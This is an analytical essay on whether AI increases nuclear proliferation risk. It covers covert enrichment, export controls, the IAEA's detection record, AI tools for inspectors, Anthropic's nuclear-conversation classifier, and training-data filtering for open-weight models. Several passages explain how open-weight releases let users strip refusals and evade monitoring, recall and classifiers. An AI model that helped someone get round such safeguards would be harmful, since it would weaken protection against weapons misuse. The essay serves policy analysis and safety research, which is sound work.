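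Kemp studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. He found that the technical barrier gradually disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes his conclusion that 14 countries acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". He thought many or most of today's developing countries could arguably find similar resources.

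If so, supply controls were becoming less effective long before anyone worried about language models. An export control works by denying a country something it cannot make itself, and the list of such things gets shorter as the country's industry improves. Kemp did not want to abolish the controls. He accepted that they force a state to develop the technology at home and spend time fixing whatever goes wrong, and that they can keep it from building the best machines, as Peter Jenkins points out in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. But he saw them as a source of delay, and thought lasting protection had to come from politics.

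Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, largely agrees and gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty much of the credit for the small number of nuclear states. By his count, nine countries were known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining the treaty. Seven gave it up, by choice or under persuasion, well before they had a weapon. He says this is because members value the security the treaty gives them and do not want an arms race with their neighbours. Some may also fear being attacked before they can build a bomb.

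At a Carnegie Endowment (2010) event four years before Kemp's article, Matthew Kroenig and David Albright said that would-be nuclear powers rarely build a programme on their own, because other governments, companies and smuggling networks help them. This seems to contradict Kemp's finding that most countries with enrichment plants managed without help (13 out of 20, in Jenkins's summary). But Kroenig and Albright were describing countries and groups that pursued weapons, while Kemp's sample also includes countries such as Italy and Sweden, which developed centrifuges and never built a bomb. Both claims could be true if the countries that most wanted weapons were often the least able to make their own equipment.

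This difference also limits what Kemp's sample can prove. Italy and Sweden show that a country can develop a centrifuge by itself, but not that a government with many enemies could build a whole plant in secret and carry the work through to a weapon. Kemp says that running a research and development programme is still hard, and that Libya and possibly Iraq failed because of their own institutions, which is close to Hymans's view.

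No new country has acquired nuclear weapons in the 12 years since Kemp's article. He would say that most governments do not want them, because many have strong economic and security ties with the United States and would lose more than they gained, and some are satisfied to know they could build a weapon if they had to. But the record would be the same if enrichment were harder than he believes. The best evidence comes from governments that clearly wanted the bomb and tried to get it, and there are too few of them to settle the question.

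If Kemp is right, AI adds much less to enrichment than Allison and Herzog suggest, because many states could already enrich uranium in the 1980s. The number of nuclear states would then depend mainly on how many governments feel threatened or want the status of having nuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog themselves call geopolitical tensions and security concerns the most potent driver of the pursuit of these weapons. A broken alliance or a neighbour's bomb could therefore do more to spread them than a new AI model.

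However, Kemp's argument implies that covert enrichment was a danger before AI, and that restricting AI would leave most of that danger in place.

### What AI could add

AI could conceivably help most with information, less with planning and least with physical production. But information was never very scarce, and Jenkins notes that the information needed for enrichment has long been public. A model could make it quicker to find and easier to follow, but a country like Libya would still lack the people to act on it.

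Language models could help more with planning. Allison and Herzog suggest that such models may guide decisions throughout the fuel cycle, the industrial steps that prepare nuclear fuel and deal with it after use. A model could help managers compare options, order the work and diagnose faults. Pakistan might have avoided its costly change of plan with better advice.

Even on Kemp's account, AI could also do the most damage to export controls by helping with planning. If the controls now work mainly by making a state spend years on trial and error, a tool that shortens that process makes them less effective. This is probably the best argument that AI matters for enrichment. Its strength depends on how many of the delays came from technical problems rather than from waiting for equipment, materials or a political decision. The four national histories suggest that technical problems caused only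 some of them.

An AI model can provide advice on physical production, but not uranium, equipment or experienced staff. Factories increasingly use AI to control machines and check quality, but this helps most where a modern factory already exists. A country that must keep its work secret cannot freely hire the companies that have such factories.

### Could 3D printing get round export controls?

3D printing, also called additive manufacturing, builds an object in layers from a digital file. Allison and Herzog suggest that combining it with AI "may allow the manufacture of parts for fissile material production" and so undermine export controls. These controls work best on goods that have to cross a border, where officials can stop them. A country that printed its own parts would need to import only the files, which are much easier to move.

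Allison and Herzog suggest that AI and 3D printing together "may allow" countries to escape export controls. They cite articles on 3D printing by Christopher (2015) and Volpe (2019), and a 2025 paper by Almeldein and colleagues on language models in nuclear energy research. Christopher and Volpe wrote before today's language models existed, so they could not have tested the two technologies together. Allison and Herzog name no country that has used the combination in this way. Their wording is suitably cautious, and the claim is best read as a conjecture.

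Montgomery is sceptical, and he cites the same article by Christopher as evidence that 3D printing itself requires a lot of tacit knowledge and machinery. Printing is slow, works less well for larger parts, and requires skilled manual work before and after. Engineers also know less about how printed parts behave than about conventionally made ones. Governments already control some of the materials, so orders for them could reveal a programme, as orders for equipment have in the past. Printing also would not hide the finished plant, which would give off as much heat as any other.

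Montgomery found no evidence that 3D printing had increased the risk of states or other groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction. He expects countries that already have advanced nuclear arsenals to benefit most. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, similarly argued in a paper on the technology's limits that in most cases 3D printing gives no advantage to a terrorist group, or even a state, trying to build a nuclear weapon in secret.

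The sceptics' evidence is ageing, because most of the studies that Montgomery cites on 3D printing date from before 2020, and both printers and AI have improved a great deal since. Governments do not publish what they make in secret, so a lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist. AI could plausibly reduce the skill that printing requires, for example by helping inexperienced staff to prepare files and recognise faulty parts.

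Even so, a state would need printers, materials and competent operators at home, and the printed parts would have to work reliably for a long time. Nobody has publicly shown that AI can make up for a lack of these things in a nuclear programme. A country that had them all might not need to print the parts, since Kemp's history suggests it could probably make them by older methods.

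## How secret programmes are found, and what AI adds to detection

A government that builds a secret enrichment plant has to keep it hidden for years. The IAEA's inspectors are formally responsible for detecting it, but there are few of them. According to the IAEA, its Department of Safeguards has around 870 people, of whom about 275 are inspectors who regularly visit sites. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities (IAEA, 2025), but governments had told it about those facilities. To find an undeclared plant, inspectors need other kinds of evidence and often help.

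### Where the evidence comes from

Each non-nuclear member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors start by comparing this account with what they count and measure. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. The agency aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), so inspectors have to check such material often.

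The agency has to verify that a country's declaration is both correct and complete. Checking that it is correct is mostly careful accounting. Checking that it is complete is much harder, because inspectors would have to satisfy themselves that there is nothing undeclared anywhere else in the country, and visits to declared sites cannot show that. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies the same distinction to AI.

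The IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol in 1997 to help it check that states have declared all their nuclear material and activities. A state that accepts this voluntary agreement reports on more of its nuclear work, including some research and manufacturing that involves no nuclear material, and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. In 2004, soon after South Korea's protocol came into force, its government told the IAEA that South Korean scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier, which routine inspections had missed. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021, and the agency cannot credibly rule out undeclared nuclear material there until Iran applies it again.

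Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths, which laboratories check for microscopic traces of nuclear material. This technique, called environmental sampling, can reveal work that a government never declared. But inspectors have to get into the building first, and a trace may not show who did the work or where.

Commercial satellites can photograph a country without its government's permission. They now provide detailed images daily, so the IAEA and private researchers can watch for construction, traffic and damage, but the images usually don't show what is happening under a roof.

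Trade records can reveal a secret programme before there is anything to photograph, because most countries have to import some of the equipment they need. Exporters, banks and customs offices hold most of these records, and the IAEA sees only what they or their governments choose to share.

Intelligence agencies intercept communications and talk to informants and defectors, who may know exactly what a building is for. This can be the most specific kind of evidence, but it is hard to check, and some of it is false. In March 2003 the IAEA told the UN Security Council that US-supplied documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic.

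### What exposed Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria

The IAEA inspected Iraq regularly in the 1980s and reported nothing wrong. Some of Iraq's secret nuclear work was going on in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a research centre the inspectors visited. Only Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War exposed the programme, about ten years after it began. The Security Council then gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere, and with help from intelligence agencies and a defector they uncovered most of the programme within months.

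Iraq had exploited the IAEA's practice of inspecting mainly the sites that governments declared. In 1992 the agency's governing board asked states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. The old rule had let them wait until about six months before nuclear material arrived. The agency also began taking environmental samples more widely, and then drew up the Additional Protocol.

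Inspectors had their clearest success in North Korea. By 1992, the reactor that produced the country's plutonium had been running for about six years. North Korea declared that year that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. American satellite images also showed two places that looked like undeclared waste stores. North Korea refused the agency's request to see them, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. The inspectors had discovered the false declaration but could not make North Korea correct it. The dispute strengthened the case for the Additional Protocol, which North Korea never accepted.

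Outsiders were less successful at tracking North Korea's uranium enrichment. The United States accused the country of a secret enrichment effort in 2002, but neither American analysts nor the IAEA could say how far the work had got. In November 2010 North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker, a visiting American scientist, a finished centrifuge hall at Yongbyon, a nuclear site that analysts had been photographing from space since the 1980s.

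In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, named two secret sites, including Iran's first enrichment plant, then under construction at Natanz. Inspectors first visited the plant in February 2003. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits the IAEA's monitoring with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment facilities, but the exiles had already said where to look. The inspectors then traced the enrichment work back about 18 years, and particles in their samples pointed to second-hand equipment from Pakistan.

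Iran signed the Additional Protocol in December 2003 and applied it until February 2006. In 2004, in response to the wider exposure of A.Q. Khan's network, the Security Council required all states to outlaw help for non-state groups seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Allison and Herzog say the affair also prompted new ways of combining data on trade, shipping and personal networks.

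Intelligence services found Iran's second enrichment plant, at Fordow. The American, British and French leaders announced it in September 2009, a few days after Iran had written to the IAEA about it. Their services had been watching the site for several years. Inspectors visited the next month and found no centrifuges installed, so the plant was exposed before it could enrich uranium, with little help from routine inspection. Tougher sanctions followed in 2010, and a 2015 agreement gave inspectors much closer access to Iran's enrichment programme.

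The IAEA learned of a suspected reactor in Syria only after it had been destroyed. Israel concluded that a building in the eastern desert was a nuclear reactor and bombed it in September 2007, about six years after construction began. The United States published its intelligence in April 2008, including photographs from inside the building. IAEA inspectors visited that June, after Syria had cleared the site, and found uranium particles. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor. No major safeguards reform followed, and Syria did not adopt the Additional Protocol.

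North Korea's plutonium is therefore the only case here in which inspectors made the first decisive discovery. A tool that helped inspectors get through routine work at declared sites would have made little difference in the other cases. A tool that picked out an odd purchase or an unexplained building from a mass of innocent ones would have been more useful, provided that analysts could then find out what the purchase or building was for.

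### Missed programmes and false alarms

Nobody can calculate a success rate from this history, because that requires knowing how many programmes outsiders missed. Jenkins lists nine treaty members with known or suspected secret nuclear work. The public record would look the same whether outsiders had missed one more, which would mean they detected 90 per cent, or nine more, which would mean they detected half.

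We can be more confident that we know of every country that has built a bomb than of every country that has tried. A successful programme is unlikely to stay secret forever, because a government that wants to deter its enemies eventually has to let them know it has the bomb, but a government that gives up after a few years has no reason to tell anyone. We know about South Korea's small experiments because South Korea reported them. Figures for how long programmes ran before discovery also leave out any that are still hidden. Any percentage for the odds of detection, including those in Allison and Herzog's model, is therefore an assumption.

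Intelligence estimates of secret nuclear programmes have been wrong in both directions. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet nuclear test, the CIA still thought that mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. In 2002 American agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but after the invasion investigators found that it had ended in 1991. A US presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

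The same commission found that the agencies had done better on Libya. They had a good idea of what nuclear equipment Libya had obtained, but were less able to judge how well Libya could use it. Officials made a similar mistake when they repeatedly expected an Iranian bomb within a few years. AI is likely to help more with tracking equipment than with judging a foreign organisation's competence, which requires knowledge of its managers and politics that may not be in any database.

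### Iran since June 2025

Just before the war, the IAEA had figures for Iran's enriched uranium to a fraction of a kilogram. It put the total on 13 June 2025 at 9,874.9 kg, of which 440.9 kg was enriched to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60 per cent material and estimated the rest, partly from how the plants had operated in the past. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, warned that the 60 per cent material could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

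The agency stopped work in Iran when the bombing began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in late August, and in September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume elsewhere. Iran declared that agreement void in November. By the end of February 2026 the inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except for a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material, but Iran had not let them into any of the bombed sites.

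The new American and Israeli attacks on 28 February 2026 stopped inspections again. Inspectors returned to Bushehr in early June. Later that month, Grossi indicated that they would also visit the enrichment sites under an interim US-Iran deal, but Iran said this would happen only after a final deal, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). In November, Grossi told the agency's board that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter, Murphy reported.

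Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the US president is threatening to bomb its nuclear sites again. It is also worried about confidentiality, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that nothing technical prevents the visits and that inspectors have long been ready. The agency agrees with Iran that nobody should attack nuclear facilities, but says its inspection rights do not depend on the threat going away.

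Outsiders have learned a lot about Iran's uranium without being there. A satellite photographed a truck carrying 18 containers at an entrance to the Isfahan tunnel complex on 9 June 2025, four days before the first strikes. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), François Diaz-Maurin argues that the containers probably held highly enriched uranium, and that Iran could have moved up to 540 kg to Isfahan, possibly its whole stock. According to Reuters, Grossi said in March 2026 that the IAEA believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was in the tunnels.

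The IAEA also saw regular traffic near the tunnel entrance in satellite images, and activity at the Natanz and Fordow enrichment sites. It told its board that without access it could not confirm the nature or purpose of the activity at the bombed sites.

Inspectors have lost access in Iran, but satellites can still watch the country from a distance, and laboratories could still analyse samples if anyone could collect them. Grossi told the IAEA board in June 2026 that the agency had lost what it calls continuity of knowledge (IAEA, 2026). Inspectors who follow a container from one check to the next know what is in it, but after a gap they have to find and measure everything again. The former officials who spoke to Furlong in *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'* say that success will depend on how much access inspectors get. AI could compare satellite images faster,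 but it could not measure the uranium in a container inside a mountain.

Part of the gap predates the war. Inspectors have had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so the agency cannot say how many centrifuges the country has. It also cannot say whether Iran has stopped enriching.

### What AI does for inspectors now

At the sites inspectors can still reach, AI is useful mainly because the cameras record far more than people can watch. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), describes a tool that cuts the number of recorded events needing manual review by 98 per cent "while still spotting everything that matters". Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, which works alongside the IAEA, uses the tool.

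The 98 per cent is one of the few published performance figures, and it measures saved labour, not how often the tool would catch someone secretly removing nuclear material. Footage of real thefts or diversions is very rare, so developers have to test their tools largely on normal operations and staged or artificial examples. The claim that the tool misses nothing important comes from the organisation that built it. Even so, an inspector who no longer has to watch thousands of hours of normal operations has more time to investigate something strange.

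In *FatCat* (2026), Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory apply general-purpose models that handle both images and text to surveillance pictures. They say the growing volume of data will continue to strain the IAEA's resources. In *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models*, researchers from the Joint Research Centre and the IAEA describe software for training specialised models. They list the lack of ready-trained models for nuclear surveillance among their difficulties.

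The IAEA also uses AI to sort through scientific publications, industrial data and other public information. Citizen Portal quotes Grossi denying that the agency blindly follows "some mysterious AI platform" and saying that inspectors draw the conclusions. His denial suggests that some people believe it does, which is a problem for an organisation whose findings can lead to sanctions.

The main monitor of nuclear tests is the organisation preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not yet entered into force. Its worldwide network of sensors picks up vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the air and sea, and radioactive particles and gases. According to Allison and Herzog, the organisation uses machine learning to combine these signals and distinguish explosions from earthquakes. AI suits this task because earthquakes supply a huge number of examples to learn from.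 But a test usually comes near the end of a programme, after a state has produced its material and built a device, so detecting one gives little warning and mostly confirms that prevention has failed.

Research on finding secret facilities from space is less advanced. Allison and Herzog report early promise in using AI to analyse thermal satellite images, but say that automatic detection remains difficult, partly because states disguise nuclear work.

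### Pan and Cheng on language models

Yanliang Pan and Daihan Cheng, both then at the Middlebury Institute, accept that cheap, downloadable models could help someone seeking a weapon of mass destruction. In *Unleashing AI for Peace* (2025), they argue that the same technology could also help the people trying to stop them. They think that the necessary tools largely exist, but that companies have too little incentive to adapt them for this purpose.

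Pan and Cheng make their best case for language models in trade. An exporter has to work out whether a product is on a control list and whether the buyer is genuine, which involves reading long rules and inconsistent descriptions in several languages. Older expert systems were poor at this, and Pan and Cheng expect newer models to overcome many of those systems' limits. A model could flag controlled goods, help investigate buyers and look for anomalies across far more transaction records than officials could read. One that also understands images could help customs officers recognise sensitive items.

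The evidence of a purchasing network may be spread across several countries, each of which sees only a harmless-looking part. A language model would help with this old weakness in detection by connecting different spellings of a company's name or different descriptions of the same goods. The countries would have to agree to share their records, which is a diplomatic problem.

Pan and Cheng also describe uses of AI more closely related to inspection. Two American national laboratories are developing a model that would alert inspectors to possible diversion by detecting anomalies in data from plants that separate plutonium from used fuel. The model uses the transformer, the design behind most language models. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has worked for years on AI tools to discover secret production of fissile material, identify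 illegal purchases and follow relevant research. Pan and Cheng suggest that guards could use language models to search surveillance footage by asking ordinary questions.

The evidence for all this is weaker than the list suggests. Several of the examples use image recognition or anomaly detection and would work without a language model. Others are plans, or agencies' hopes for their own projects. Pan and Cheng cite Toshiba as a company already using machine learning to check buyers against export control lists, but that example comes from the firm that sold Toshiba the software. They give no figures on how many illegal shipments or secret sites any of these tools has found.

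Language models have become much more capable since that paper was written in April 2025, so the document-reading tasks are now easier. But better models cannot supply missing records or get inspectors into sites that are closed to them.

### Why adoption is slow

False alarms are a basic problem in any search for something very rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system screens 100,000 shipments, ten of which belong to a secret programme. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the innocent ones. Officials would have about 1,009 alerts to investigate, and fewer than one in a hundred would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would still leave about 100 false alerts alongside the nine real ones.

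A false alarm does little harm if an inspector only looks at a few extra pictures from a power station, but it could be a disaster, as the mistaken judgements about Iraq were, if a government responds by imposing sanctions or dropping bombs. AI is therefore easier to justify as a way to decide where people should look next than as evidence against a state.

The IAEA also has to explain its conclusions. Its 35-country board decides whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement, and the accused state will dispute the evidence. Inspectors can show the board a laboratory result and describe how they got it, but they would find it much harder to defend an accusation based on a neural network's score. Pan and Cheng write that the IAEA recognises both the difficulty of seeing how algorithms reach their outputs and a shortage of data as challenges in using AI for computer security at nuclear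 sites.

Confidentiality makes the shortage of data worse. Plant operators do not want competitors to see how their processes work, and governments do not want enemies to see the layout of their nuclear sites, so an inspectorate cannot simply send its footage to a commercial AI company. Open-weight models might help because the inspectorate could use them without the footage leaving the building, but the same privacy would make them attractive to a secret weapons programme.

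Funding is another obstacle. The extra monitoring in Iran under the Additional Protocol and the 2015 agreement cost an estimated €10.4 million a year, of which €4.6 million came from voluntary contributions, according to the IAEA (2025). By August 2025, donors had pledged only enough to cover the work on the 2015 agreement until January 2026. *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*, which sets out what the agency wants donors to support, includes both AI tools for advanced analysis and the replacement of critical instruments in the laboratories that analyse environmental samples. If donors do not pay for both, the AI tools will compete for money with equipment that produces some of the agency's strongest evidence.

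The agency knows it has to catch up. The IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop* describes a three-day meeting on AI in January 2025, to which the agency invited outside specialists, partly to teach its staff about recent advances. Allison and Herzog warn that promising algorithms may sit unused for years because of slow testing, bureaucracy, and concerns about sovereignty and commercial secrets. A weapons programme can try a new model the day it comes out, whereas the agency needs the 35 governments on its board to trust the results.

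This is a disadvantage for the IAEA, but it matters less for detection as a whole. National intelligence services found Fordow and the Syrian reactor, and they have more money than the agency and fewer people to persuade. They can use an unreliable AI system to generate leads and then check them by other means. Some have probably gone much further with AI than the inspectors have, but they do not publish their results, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the detectors' advantage over secret programmes depends on undisclosed tools.

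## What open-weight models change

A government that asked a hosted model for help with a secret weapons programme would reveal the programme to a company, usually a foreign one, which could warn its own government. If it ran an open-weight model on its own computers, nobody else would see the questions. This privacy is the clearest advantage of open weights for a state that is hiding its work, and it could justify using an open model even if that model were slightly worse.

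### Where a developer can stop misuse

A developer has roughly five chances to stop someone from misusing a model, and it loses most of them by publishing the weights.

| Point of control | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer can remove dangerous material before training | The developer can do the same, and every copy starts without the material |
| Refusals | The developer trains the model to refuse and adds filters around it | The developer can train the model to refuse, but users can undo this and drop the filters |
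| Monitoring | The developer can look for signs of misuse in conversations | Only the user sees the conversations |
| Account closure | The developer can check who its customers are and shut some out | There is no account to close |
| Recall | The developer can correct or withdraw the model | Existing copies keep working |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) shows that these losses are already happening. People have produced thousands of modified open-weight models specifically so that they will not refuse requests. When outside testers found that OpenAI's April 2025 update to its hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous version. It could not recall gpt-oss-120b in the same way, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

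A developer can keep some control for a while by releasing a model in stages. Moonshot, a Chinese company, offered its Kimi K3.1 Pro model through its own apps in October 2026 and published the weights 12 days later. Casper and colleagues point out that a staged release lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and change its plans. Twelve days may be enough to notice an obvious fault, but the delay would matter little to a weapons programme that lasts for years.

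One company's caution also does little if another company publishes a similar model. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), gives an example from 2025. Anthropic warned that its hosted model Claude Opus 4 might help people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published an open-weight model with few restrictions that scored higher on general tests. CFG accepts that these tests differ from Anthropic's risk tests, so the comparison does not prove that DeepSeek's model was as dangerous, but it does show that protection depends largely on the least cautious developer of a capable open model.

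### The nuclear classifier

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a nuclear-weapons safeguard for hosted models, a classifier it had built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and American national laboratories. A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories, as a spam filter does with email. This one is meant to flag conversations that suggest someone is developing a nuclear weapon, but not discussions of nuclear energy, medicine and policy. The two are hard to tell apart because a physicist and a would-be bomb-maker may ask similar questions, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) explains.

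NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude models in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that they could share. The NNSA could not hand over classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so they tested the classifier on artificial conversations. Anthropic generated more than 300 of these, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly.

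The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless conversations. Overall, it labelled 96.2 per cent of the conversations correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test conversations were harmful, whereas Anthropic says that nuclear conversations of any kind are rare in real use. If the test included about 300 conversations, only about 80 were harmless. Finding no false alarms in 80 conversations is statistically compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of nearly 4 per cent, which would produce a great many false alarms on a popular service.

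The classifier did produce some false positives in real use. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing those events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were deliberately sending worrying requests and did not know it was running. Anthropic called the classifier an experimental addition and was applying it to only part of Claude's traffic.

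Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls the project security theatre. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. This is a good argument about classified design details, but it is less convincing about the help that Allison and Herzog have in mind, which is mostly explaining published science to people who lack experience. A classifier might flag someone seeking that kind of help for a weapon even if the model knew no secrets.

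Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could build similar classifiers. That could protect more hosted models but not downloaded ones, because the classifier has to run on a computer that the conversation passes through, and a downloaded model can run entirely on the user's own computers. A developer could publish a classifier alongside its weights, but a weapons programme would have no reason to switch it on.

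### Taking knowledge out of the training data

To protect a downloaded model, a developer has to build the protection into the weights. The most promising way is to remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested this with biology. They trained several models from scratch, some on a full set of text and others on a set from which an automatic filter had removed documents related to biological weapons. The stricter version of the filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents, including many harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training. They then asked the models multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

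The filtered models scored much lower on this biology, and in one version of the test they did no better than guessing, but they matched the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. They also withstood the researchers' attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 rounds of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Protections that developers add after training failed more than ten times sooner.

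O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms, and that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it. They argue that such a model would probably add little, because a person who can find the information can also read it. That may be true of a simple fact, but an inexperienced team might need help to understand a difficult technical paper. A government is also more likely than a lone criminal to have its own specialists and documents.

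The models in the study were small, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and could not match even other open models of their size. Results from small models do not always hold for large ones, but there is some evidence that filtering works better as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, by filtering individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model was as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. But the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than a thousand times as many.

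In a similar experiment, Anthropic researchers filtered text on nuclear weapons, as well as chemical, biological and radiological ones, out of a model's pretraining data (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). They report that this lowered the model's score on harmful questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Because even the unfiltered model scored close to guessing, it had little relevant knowledge, and the experiment is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a more knowledgeable model. The paper also gives no separate result for nuclear questions.

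### What happened with Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot filtered the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading commercial model, removing material related to cyberattacks but keeping general programming, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that, on Moonshot's own hacking test, a version trained on unfiltered data solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 per cent. Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent.

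That effect is real, but the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3 per cent. In three months Moonshot's open models became much better at hacking even though the company was trying to limit that skill, probably because hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming, which Moonshot was deliberately improving.

Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it seems to have managed this. DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, a record for open models that Moonshot's would have beaten without the removals. But anyone who wants a model that is better at hacking can download DeepSeek's instead. Filtering by one company, like caution by one company, doesn't stop people from getting the capability from another.

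### Why nuclear knowledge may be harder to separate

Most of what a new nuclear state needs to know is ordinary physics and engineering, so when it comes to filtering training data, nuclear knowledge is probably more like hacking than like the biology in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well on precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents. Some facts about nuclear weapons fit that description, but metallurgy, fluid dynamics and scientific programming are spread across an enormous number of harmless documents.

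The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar point about the theft of nuclear material and sabotage of nuclear sites. It says that in this field, unlike biology or chemistry, it can be difficult to identify specific knowledge that is harmful on its own. It also calls the effectiveness of data filtering an open research question. Weapon design, which the forum left out, involves some plainly sensitive knowledge, but governments classify much of it, so it should not be in a commercial model's training data anyway.

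Filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Casper and colleagues add that it has been less successful with niche scientific topics. A filter broad enough to remove nuclear physics and related engineering would make a model less useful to people who run reactors, treat cancer or inspect nuclear plants. A narrow filter would affect them less, but would leave the general skills that a weapons programme is most likely to want from a model.

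Rathi and Radford's experiment gives some reason for hope, because it removed medical knowledge without noticeably damaging knowledge of biology, which overlaps heavily with medicine. Nobody has published a comparable result for nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. Even with a successful filter, a model would lack facts about weapons but could still debug a simulation.

Outsiders also find it hard to tell what developers have removed. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it filtered the training data of its 2025 open-weight model, gpt-oss, for hazardous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content, using filters built for GPT-4o. OpenAI stressed biology and did not say how much nuclear material it removed. Casper and colleagues cite research that found one attempt at filtering gpt-oss ineffective, but they warn that comparisons are difficult because developers often omit basic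 details. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases of "open" models and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by a few months on most general measures. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures how long before the release of each major open model's weights a public hosted model had first reached the same score. The scores come from an Artificial Analysis index that allows comparisons over time. Several leading open models since 2024 were between two and six months behind at release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open model on 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon Ergo, the best American open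 model, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates are close to this. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the lag on its own index has averaged four months since January 2026. Mozilla gets about 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete, though it has campaigned for open software for decades and has an interest in showing open models doing well.

The gap looks larger on tests that developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by about four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because some developers of open models, knowingly or not, train them to do well on public questions. A weapons programme would ask questions that appear on no public test, so the longer estimate may be the better guide to what an open model could do for it.

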